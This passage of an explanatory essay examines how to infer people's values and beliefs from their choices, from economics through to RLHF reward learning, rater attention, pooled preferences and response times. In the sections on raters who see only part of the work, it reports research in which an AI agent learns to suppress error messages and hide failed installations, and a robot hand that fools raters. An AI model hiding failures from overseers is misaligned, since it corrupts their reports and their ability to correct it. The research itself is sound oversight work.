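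Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also compared actual preferences with preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that the probabilities this method yields depend on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical distribution, so they may not be unique. It also found that Karni and Schmeidler's approach does give a unique answer. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) proposes using hypothetical conditional preferences to separate beliefs from state-dependent utility.

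All these methods rely on preferences that nobody can observe in choices, because no experimenter can offer Mr. Smith a lottery over his wife's survival. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must rely on more than choices. The formula supports his argument, since the rescaled utilities reproduce every choice among bets and offering more bets would not help.

### Asking people for probabilities

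In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski pointed out that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. He criticised economists for usually dealing with this by assuming what people expected. A teenager who leaves school early may expect little extra pay from further study, or may expect a lot and not care much about money. A grant or better information about wages would affect the teenager differently in each case. Manski proposed asking people directly for their expectations, as percentages, and using the answers to replace or check the assumptions.

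Many economists had long distrusted what people say about themselves and preferred to study what they do. Since the early 1990s, however, large surveys have regularly asked people how likely they think certain events are. The American Health and Retirement Study, for example, asks older people about their chance of living to a given age. Most people are willing to answer, and their answers vary with their health in sensible ways. Respondents who died in the following years had on average given themselves lower chances of survival than those who lived. The answers are less reliable as exact numbers, because people round heavily and an answer of 50 sometimes seems to mean "I have no idea", which is closer to ambiguity than to a belief in even odds.

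Even a rounded answer can narrow the range a great deal. If Ines says 20% and means somewhere from 15% to 25%, the harm of getting wet is between 8 and about 13. Before she answered, it could have been any number from 2 up. The observer now has to assume that she answers honestly and acts on the belief she reports. Paying respondents for accuracy would give them a reason to take care, but Baccelli notes that most practical methods for eliciting beliefs are forms of betting. For someone in Mr. Smith's position, the payment would bring back the problem the question was meant to avoid.

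### Assuming that people are right

Economists who study choices over time usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happened. If it rains on 20% of mornings like this one, Ines must think the chance of rain is 20%, and getting wet must be a harm of 10 to her.

Rawat and Rust call rational expectations "a strong identifying assumption". Tomas's choices between home and clinic supply two free numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, one discount factor and four beliefs about where each action leads. Assuming rational expectations removes the four beliefs from the unknowns, leaving five.

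The observer can check the assumption only in part. If rain is three times as common under dark clouds as under the usual sky, but Ines will put up with only twice the nuisance, she either misjudges the weather or minds rain differently on different days. If the ratios match, she could still be overestimating the chance of rain by the same factor under every sky, and the observer would then overestimate the harm by that factor with no sign of the error. The assumption seems most reasonable when people face the same situation often and soon learn how it turned out, and much less reasonable for an operation that a patient undergoes once. When it fails, the observer can mistake ignorance for a preference, as with Tomas and the door he didn't know was blocked.

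An observer can also infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If nothing else matters to the server, a preference for serving wide at a particular score can only mean that the server thinks it gives a better chance of winning the game. The study could therefore identify how servers believed each direction affected their chance of winning.

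Knowing the reward was not enough to identify a server's beliefs, because a server choosing among three directions at a given score provides two independent choice probabilities but holds three beliefs about the next point, one for each direction. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restricted the form the beliefs could take. Rawat and Rust consider both this restriction and the assumed reward reasonable. The reward is plausible because the rules of tennis define winning, although a player who is far ahead might also care about saving energy. No such rules determine whether Ines should mind getting wet.

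### Raters who see only part of the work

The same confusion of wants and beliefs arises when people train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, raters compare a system's outputs. A program infers a reward function from their comparisons, and further training steers the system towards higher reward. Raters choose based on what they think the system did, which may differ from what it actually did.

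In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of an AI's work. In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install two programs for a graphics card, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden error gives such logs a fairly good rating, so an agent trained as if the ratings were accurate learns to hide errors.

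Giving the program the rater's exact beliefs on seeing each log would not always be enough to work out what the rater values, even though Ines's belief was enough to work out how much she minds rain. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent was suppressing them, and rates the result as worth 5. The rater may value both kinds of success at 5, or may value an ordinary success at 0 and a success with errors suppressed at 50, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. A system trained on the second pair of values would have a strong incentive to suppress errors, even if the program had the rater's beliefs exactly right.

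Lang and colleagues proved a general version for raters who follow the exponential formula. Unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each course of events up to an added constant and a set of changes they call the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. In the example, lowering the value of an ordinary success by 5 and raising that of a success with errors suppressed by 45 averages to zero after a clean log, and leaves every comparison unchanged. Unlike potential shaping in an unchanged environment, such a change can alter which behaviour is best.

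How much ambiguity remains depends on what the rater sees. In another example, the agent can prove that an installation worked by making the log longer than the rater would like, and there the comparisons do determine the rewards up to a constant. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the two examples. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of them, and ignoring those beliefs never did. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the agent to keep hiding errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

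### Modelling what raters notice

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models a rater as thinking in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or easy to read. The rater forms an impression of how strongly each feature is present, multiplies it by how much they like that feature, and adds up the results. This is simpler than forming a probability for every possible sequence of events behind a log, which nobody does. In an early experiment, raters watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A program given the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering near it.

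Lang and Forré give an example with four features of computer code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater scores four blocks of code, one of which is valid but contains a vulnerability that the rater misses. Suppose the rater gives this block a 3, because valid code is worth 3 to them. The rater sees no vulnerabilities in the other blocks either, so the scores give no information about how much the rater dislikes them, and even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits. If we wrongly assumed that the rater had spotted the flaw, we could work out from the other blocks that validity is worth 3, and would conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter.

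One more block resolves this. Suppose it is also valid, but the rater notices a vulnerability in it and scores it −5. The difference between the two scores shows that a vulnerability is worth −8 to the rater. The missed vulnerability doesn't distort this estimate because the program takes into account that the rater missed it. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that raters believe they are seeing are varied enough that every combination that can occur is a weighted sum of them.

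An assumption about what people want can sometimes replace a missing observation. For example, three ratings are too few for a program to learn how much a child likes each of four story features. If the program assumes that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary stories, three ratings are enough. But the ratings cannot show whether this assumption is true.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an exact model of what raters believe, or even a list of the features they use. They therefore look for a broader model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings the true model allows. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer even though the true model is unknown. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so making it broad enough to be confident that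 it covers the true model may make it too broad to settle anything. A model that can't fit the ratings is too narrow, but fitting them doesn't show that it is broad enough, because it must also be right about behaviour that the raters never saw or misunderstood. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already encode the concepts people use, but leave testing this to future work.

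## Do comparison labels show what the people giving them value?

Raters' choices between pairs of answers reliably show what they value when they all want the same things and look equally closely at every pair. If some raters want different things, or look more closely at some pairs than at others, the usual method can produce a wrong ranking that no number of additional choices will correct.

Companies train chatbots on raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. Each choice is called a *comparison label*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns rewards from these labels, and the chatbot is trained to give answers with higher rewards. The reward model is usually a language model altered to give each answer a single number. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but assumes the same relationship between choices and rewards.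 In the cases discussed here, raters see both answers in full, though in other cases they can't see everything the AI did.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952. It is the exponential formula applied to two options:

log [P(A chosen over B) / P(B chosen over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing A, which are 0.41 if 60% of raters choose A and 2.20 if 90% do.

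If the model of raters' choices is correct, unlimited labels give the reward difference for every pair that raters compared. Adding the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C gives the difference between A and C. The labels therefore point identify rewards up to an added constant, but only among answers connected by a chain of comparisons. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects a recipe to tax advice. A reward model scores both, but the labels don't determine which score should be higher.

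*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts without the Bradley–Terry assumption. Comparison data then determine how often people choose each answer in each pair they saw, but researchers must add a model to infer anything about rewards.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a wall getting damp. Answer A is long and explains the cause first, B is a short list of steps, and C is a shorter list that leaves out an important step. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. The company asks raters about each pair equally often and has so many labels that sampling error is negligible.

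Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward should exceed C's by about 0.41 + 2.20, or 2.6, so 93% of raters should choose A over C. Only 60% do, so no three rewards fit the labels exactly. The program still returns the closest fit, which is 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 65% (the average of 40% and 90%) and C wins 25%, so the fitted rewards rank B first, A second and C last. Whether B deserves first place depends on why the raters chose as they did.

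### Raters who look harder at some pairs

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

log-odds of a choice = default + attention × reward difference

The reward difference is the one the rater would see after weighing everything relevant. *Attention* is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that difference affects the choice. The *default* is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its worth, such as its position on the screen. The formula resembles one from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information once more of it isn't worth the effort. Xing presents it as a simplified model suggested by that theory, not derived from it.

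When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better for a reason few raters noticed. The Bradley–Terry model always assumes the first, which is a bad assumption when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading.

Suppose that all the raters, if they read carefully, would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and that there are no defaults. B and C are both lists, so the missing step is obvious when they appear side by side, and attention is 2.20. Raters skim the long answer, so attention is 0.41 when they compare A with B and 0.20 when they compare A with C. These numbers produce exactly the labels above. Every majority is right, and the fitted ranking is wrong. (Xing's own example is almost the same, with log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.)

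An observer can check whether any set of rewards fits the labels by moving from one answer to the next until returning to the first, adding up the log-odds for each pair along the way. Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly if and only if the total is zero around every such loop. For the damp wall, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20, so no set of rewards fits exactly. If attention were the same for every pair, one would fit, because equal attention only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor.

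Labels can pass this test and still misrepresent what raters value. Suppose attention is 0.3 in every comparison, and raters' bias towards long answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one, whatever it contains. If a short answer is worth 1 more than a long one, the log-odds of choosing the short answer are 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.2, so 55% of raters choose the worse answer. The log-odds still add up to zero around every loop and the model fits perfectly, but the reward it estimates includes the bias towards length.

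A better program couldn't fix this, because the labels don't separate the formula's rewards, attention and defaults. If defaults can vary from pair to pair, any rewards fit the labels. An observer could claim that C is worth 2, B 1 and A 0, with attention 1 throughout, and attribute the raters' choices to defaults of 1.41 towards A over B, 2.41 towards A over C and 3.20 towards B over C. This is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the defaults in place of the habit planner.

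If we assume there are no defaults, a majority for A over B can only mean that A is worth more, so the order A, B, C is identified. The sizes of the rewards are not identified, since 100, 1 and 0 fit just as well as 2, 1 and 0 once the attention numbers change to match. The Bradley–Terry answer, which puts B on top, is outside the identified set.

### How many labels inattention costs

Low attention also makes labels less informative even when the observer knows how low it is. Suppose there are no defaults and the observer wants to know which of two answers is better, given that one is worth d more than the other. To keep the chance of error at or below α, Xing shows that the number of labels must be at least

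4(1 − 2α)² / (attention × d)²

For a 5% chance of error and a difference of 1, at least 324 labels are needed when attention is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when it is 0.01. At zero attention every label is a coin toss, and no number of labels is enough. Attention and difference enter the formula only as a product, so a large difference that raters barely notice can take as many labels to detect as a tiny one they see clearly. Choosing better pairs to compare doesn't get around the limit if raters pay no more attention to them.

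### Votes on chatbots and tilted bars

Xing applied the loop test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties (31% of the total) and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing was left with 32 connected models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Every set of scores left at least 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Some of that is chance, because sampling error alone stops the loops adding up exactly. Xing therefore simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% or more in about 0.8% of them.

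The departure from a single score is small. Using the best scores instead of each pair's own win rate loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The departure also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the result weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when sparsely compared pairs were also included. The departure could also have causes other than uneven attention, since the votes came from many people with many different prompts. And a small departure doesn't prove that the scores measure quality, because a shared taste for long answers would not show up in the loops.

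Xing used an older experiment with known right answers to observe attention more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle, while the experimenters recorded how long they took and where they looked. People's sensitivity to the difference between the bars varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70 per step. With a difference of one step and no default, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

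A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, and the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a whole step of real difference. That may reflect a default, or people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose. The experiment shows that people vary a lot in how strongly a difference affects their choices. It doesn't show how large the effect is when raters compare chatbot answers, because judging angles is a different task.

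### Raters who want different things

The labels for the damp wall could also come from raters who all read carefully. Six in ten value A at 10 and B at 3. The other four in ten don't want an explanation, so they value A at 0. Of those four, three value B at 3 and one values it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. If raters always choose the answer they value more, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 90%, as before.

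In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. They proved that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*.

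On average, raters value A at 6, B at 2.8 and C at 2, but B has the highest Borda count. The count depends on how often an answer wins, regardless of how much it matters to the people who chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a lower score, though it matters enormously to a minority.

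Replacing the Borda count with another way of pooling votes wouldn't recover the average. Suppose the six in ten value A at 4 instead of 10. Every rater still makes the same choices, but A's average falls to 2.4, below B's 2.8. The two populations are observationally equivalent, but A has the higher average in the first and B in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the order of the averages.

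Pooling does less harm when raters disagree in the same way about every answer. If each rater's departures from the average are independent across answers, equally spread, and not too oddly distributed, the Borda order matches the order of averages. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that, even without these assumptions, the pooled ranking preserves the order of two answers when all raters agree on it, because the preferred answer beats any third answer at least as often as the other does.

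Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooled labels on a real data set in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models and checked how often each preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the unsafe answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
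| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Part of this hidden context was artificial. In the original data, the two groups had judged different kinds of prompts, so the prompt indicated which aim applied. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite aim. The pooled figures therefore show what happens when the aim is hidden, not how much damage the original data would do.

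### What has followed since 2023

Later work has mostly extended the Borda result or traced its consequences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with deep support. It also notes that the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so they may follow the count only roughly.

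The pooled ranking also depends on which other answers are available. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner. If we add two near-copies of B to the damp-wall answers, and raters split evenly between B and each copy, B's average win rate falls from 65% to 57.5% while A's stays at 60%. A moves into first place even though no rater's preferences have changed. Raters can also exploit this kind of rule, since those who want A to win have a reason to vote for C over B even if they prefer B.

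### Rewards with a mean and a spread

One response to disagreement is to have the reward model describe it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed models that give each answer a range of possible values, and several researchers have since used a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation s, which measures the spread. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

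where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the chance is 76%. With means of 10 and 0 and spreads of 10, it is also 76%.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons cannot fully determine a reward model that gives each response a mean and a spread. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the second ambiguity only by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

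Within a single prompt, the common multiplier only changes the unit, like measuring in inches instead of centimetres. But the formula involves only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own unit. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 4 on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters disagree more about the second.

The repair is to ask about answers one at a time. Each answer gets two labels, for whether it clears a low bar t₁ and whether it clears a higher bar t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that match the shares of "yes" labels. Then

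s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  m = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say an answer clears the low bar while 50% say it clears the high one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If only 69% say it clears the low bar, z₁ is 0.5, and the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. A single bar would give only one share, which can't determine both the mean and the spread.

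The method assumes that everyone understands the bars in the same way and that opinions follow a bell curve, which isn't true of the raters who value A at either 10 or 0. Existing data sets also rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges. The unit therefore comes from those models rather than the raters. Fang and colleagues report better predictions and better chatbot training on four data sets where raters often disagree. These results are a good reason to use the method, but they could check whether the means and spreads were right only in simulations, where the true values were known.

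### More labels or a different question

More labels of the same kind reduce sampling error, and they can make up for low attention if the observer knows how low it is and there are no defaults. Otherwise the observer needs to ask a different kind of question.

| What the observer wants to know | Would more of the same labels settle it? | What else to ask or change |
|---|---|---|
| The true win rate for a pair | Yes | Nothing |
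| Which answer is better, when attention is low but known and there are no defaults | Yes, but half the attention needs about four times the labels | Make the difference easier to notice |
| How two answers compare that no chain of comparisons connects | No | Compare new pairs that connect them |
| Whether an even split means equal worth or a missed difference | No | Measure or raise the raters' attention |
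| Which answer raters value most on average | No | Ask how much each answer is worth |
| The zero point and unit of means and spreads | No | Ask whether each answer clears two fixed bars |

Asking raters how much each answer is worth introduces another assumption. If one rater gives answer A a 10 and another gives it a 0, averaging the scores treats one rater's point as equal to the other's, and no choice by either rater could confirm that.

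A 60–40 split between A and B can come from different kinds of disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, studied what it would take to tell which kind produced it. Each rater might waver and pick A six times in ten. Or 60% of raters might always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Or 20% might prefer A while the other 80% have no preference and guess because the form makes them choose. Anonymous labels are the same in all three cases, but a company should probably treat the first as noise, offer different answers to different people in the second, and ask a clearer question in the third.

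Asking the same rater the same question twice helps show why raters disagree. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time whether everyone wavers, tastes are fixed, or most people are guessing. One rater asked twice gives different answers 48% of the time in the first case, never in the second, and 40% of the time in the third. The gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. A "no preference" button measures how many people are guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both repeated questions and the button are needed to determine the average lean, the lasting disagreement and the share without a preference, because some cases can't be told apart with only one of them.

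They tested this only on simulated raters who answered afresh each time, while real people may remember and repeat their earlier answers. Stable disagreement also doesn't always reflect different values, because raters who interpret the instructions differently will disagree as consistently as raters who want different things.

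## Can evidence other than choices, or assumptions about people, close the gap?

Evidence other than choices can narrow the range of things a person might want, but only with an assumption that connects the evidence to what the person wants. Data on how long people take to choose can replace an assumption about the random part of their choices. Self-reported feelings and measurements of brain activity can rule out some of the explanations that fit people's behaviour. An observer still needs a normative assumption to decide which of a person's tendencies are mistakes. Sometimes the person may have no complete ranking of options for the observer to find.

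### How long a choice takes

Leo has tea or coffee every afternoon and picks tea 60% of the time. Whether he likes tea better on average also depends on how his liking varies from day to day. Suppose he likes tea more by 1 unit on six days in ten, and coffee more by 4 units on the other four. The average advantage of tea is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so on average he prefers coffee. The Bradley–Terry model and most others exclude this case by assuming that the random part of a choice is symmetric, so that large swings towards coffee are as common as large swings towards tea.

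In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) replaced that assumption with a record of how long each choice took. They relied on the *chronometric effect*, people's tendency to decide faster when two options differ more. Psychologists have found it even when people judge which of two numbers is larger, and economists have found it in choices between gambles.

Let p be the probability that Leo picks tea, and let F(t) be the share of his choices of a drink that he makes within t seconds. The condition is

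F_coffee(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_tea(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition. It now requires that, for any time limit, Leo chooses tea within that limit at least as often as he chooses coffee. If he does, tea is at least as good as coffee for him, on average, in every model of this kind that fits his choices and response times.

To see why, suppose he decides within t seconds only when one drink is better by more than d. The condition then means that, for every d, tea is better by more than d at least as often as coffee is. Tea's average advantage is the probability that tea is better by more than d, added up over all values of d, minus the same sum for coffee, so it can't be negative. The observer doesn't need to know which d goes with which t.

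If Leo takes one second to choose coffee and three to choose tea, the condition fails, because within two seconds he has chosen coffee on 40% of afternoons and tea on none. The observer can't conclude that he prefers coffee either. Coffee might be better by 4 on the quick days, which would put it ahead on average, or by only 1.1, which would put tea ahead. The condition would hold if tea were the quick choice, because tea would then have the larger advantage as well as being chosen more often.

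Using response times to predict choices between options that a person has never compared requires symmetric noise. Suppose Leo picks tea over water 80% of the time and juice over water 60% of the time, and chooses faster when the advantage of the drink he picks is larger. With symmetric noise, tea's advantage over water is above its average in half of his choices between the two. These are the fastest 50 of every 80 tea choices, so the time at the 62.5th percentile of his tea choices corresponds to tea's average advantage. For juice, it is the fastest 50 of every 60, or about the 83rd percentile. If these times are 1.4 seconds for tea and 1.1 for juice, juice has the larger average advantage over water, and the observer predicts that Leo will pick juice over tea.

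In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) report that this method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks in the 2021 paper. In their own test on two sets of choices between gambles, it correctly predicted 76% and 72%. The standard methods, which assume particular formulas for the noise and for the value of money, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when they predicted how often people would choose each gamble, using the stronger assumption that noise has the same shape for every pair.

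### Quick choices that may be mistakes

The method assumes that noise averages out to zero, so that a person's average leaning is what they want. That is doubtful for Nadia, who eats cake every night. If an open cake tin tempts her every evening, the temptation doesn't average out. She may reach for the cake within a second because she loves it or because she always does, and the method would find a strong preference for cake either way. The high success rates don't change this. Response times remove the need to assume a shape for the noise, but they don't solve the problem of unknown mistakes.

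An observer who knows enough about a bias can correct for it. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows this for default options, assuming that two opposite defaults push an indifferent person equally hard. In a simple version, a company enrols its staff in a savings plan unless they opt out, and 75% stay in. A similar company enrols only staff who opt in, and 45% join. Choices alone suggest only that between 45% and 75% want the plan.

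Suppose a default pushes everyone towards it by the same amount, whichever option it is, and someone who is truly indifferent takes ten seconds to accept it. Anyone who accepts faster than that truly prefers the default option. If, within ten seconds, 60% accept the plan when it is the default and 40% accept the alternative when that is the default, the two shares add up to 100%, as they should if everyone prefers one or the other. So 60% truly want the plan. The observer doesn't need to know the ten-second limit in advance, and can find it by looking for the time at which the two shares add up to 100%.

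Benkert and colleagues tested their method on an existing experiment that also included a neutral version of the choice, and found its prediction "strikingly accurate". But the observer has to assume that a default's influence on choice is a distortion. An employee who accepts the default because she sees it as expert advice, and wants to follow such advice, isn't making a mistake.

### Ranking groups by happiness

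Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Each answer covers a range of some underlying feeling, and nobody knows how far apart the ranges are. The table shows invented answers from two towns and two ways of scoring them.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 0, 1, 3 | Average, scored 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
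| Southtown | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Northtown is happier under the first scoring and Southtown under the second, and the answers give no reason to prefer either scoring. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem is almost universal. Ranking two groups by average happiness from the answers alone requires conditions that they consider unlikely ever to hold. They say the problem remains even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

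To rank groups by average happiness, researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose this gives Northtown a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and Southtown a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If we instead measure happiness by the exponential of the original number, everyone keeps their place in the order and gives the same answer as before. But the average of the exponential of a bell curve is e^(mean + half the variance), which is about 4.5 for Northtown and 6.9 for Southtown, so the ranking reverses. When the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a different rescaling reverses the ranking. The ranking holds under every order-preserving rescaling only if the spreads are exactly equal.

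Some well-known findings depend on this choice. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang found that the shape of the curve determined both whether men had become happier relative to women and whether an American programme had made poor families happier by moving them to better-off neighbourhoods.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) proposed using response times to get around the problem. Someone who answers "very happy" at once is probably further above the cutoff for that answer than someone who hesitates, so response times can help distinguish people who give the same answer. In an online survey, they confirmed that this pattern, called the chronometric effect, exists for questions about happiness.

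With response times, a researcher can compare two groups at every level of happiness instead of only at the dividing lines between answers. If one group has a larger share of people above every level, it is happier on average however anyone stretches the scale. If each group is ahead at some levels, the ranking depends on the scale. The comparison assumes that response speed is related to happiness in the same way in both groups, or that the researcher can correct for differences. Pensioners, for example, may answer slowly because they read slowly, not because they are unsure which answer to give.

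Benkert and colleagues applied the approach to Liu and Netzer's survey to test whether extra income adds less happiness the more a person already has. Reported happiness does rise more slowly at high incomes, but this could be because people use the top of the scale sparingly. Benkert and colleagues clearly rejected the hypothesis that extra income adds more and more happiness. They did not reject the hypothesis that it adds less and less, but that does not confirm it. Response times may also help with other distortions. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses them to measure biases in how people answer surveys.

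### Looking inside the mechanism

A brain scan or a program's source code might rule out accounts that fit everything a person or program does. In a later essay, Stuart Armstrong distinguished three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an observer sees only inputs and outputs. With *white-box* access, the observer also sees the inner workings. With *structured white-box* access, the observer also knows what the parts are for, for example that one part holds beliefs and another holds goals.

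White-box access to people's brains would help. If Nadia's brain compares the cake with the fruit before she reaches for either, the creature-of-habit account is a false description of how she works. If Ines's brain stores the numbers 0.2 and 10 and multiplies them before she decides about the umbrella, the observer could learn both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet.

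This requires knowing which number is the belief, and a scan doesn't show which one it is. Suppose a program stores a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number. The numbers could measure how much the program likes each option. They could also measure how much it dislikes each one, if it is as perverse as the fruit-lover who always takes cake. Both descriptions match the mechanism step by step, but they attribute opposite goals to the program.

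Beliefs should respond to evidence, so a number that rises when clouds gather and falls when they clear is probably a belief about rain. Few people would dispute the assumption behind that label, but it doesn't help with Nadia. Suppose a scan finds one signal that rises when she sees the open tin and another that rises when she thinks about her health, and she eats cake whenever the first is stronger. We would then know exactly why she eats the cake, but not whether the first signal is a wish that a helper should respect or a weakness that she would like to be rid of.

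### Agreement about other people's mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational. If a friend misreads a label and puts salt in his coffee, everyone agrees that he didn't want salty coffee. People can't get these judgements from behaviour, so they must already share some normative assumptions. A machine that learned the same assumptions could make similar judgements.

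We rely heavily on these shared assumptions but rarely notice that we do. The discussion under the online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two explanations. The first is that a heavy coffee drinker wants to drink less but can't wake up without coffee. The second, by similar reasoning, is that someone who has never tried heroin wants it, because they would act as if they did after trying it, and that refusing it is a mistake. Both explanations can fit a person's behaviour perfectly, but most people would find the first plausible and the second absurd, for reasons unrelated to how well each predicts behaviour.

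A theory such as *resource rationality* could replace everyday judgement. It holds that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the conditions their ancestors faced, so many apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that applying the theory would be extremely hard, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. People who use contraception, for example, have goals that differ from evolution's.

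Agreement seems a better foundation than a theory of this kind, but it covers some cases much better than others. Almost everyone agrees about salt in coffee, while the participants in Slovic and Tversky's study disagreed about which gamble was rational. Widespread agreement can also be wrong. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and so treated what many people wanted as a fault in them.

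### Charity towards strangers

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how to understand a stranger whose language and beliefs are both unknown. If the stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, we can translate it as "it's raining" only by assuming that the stranger can tell when it rains. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, which is known as the *principle of charity*.

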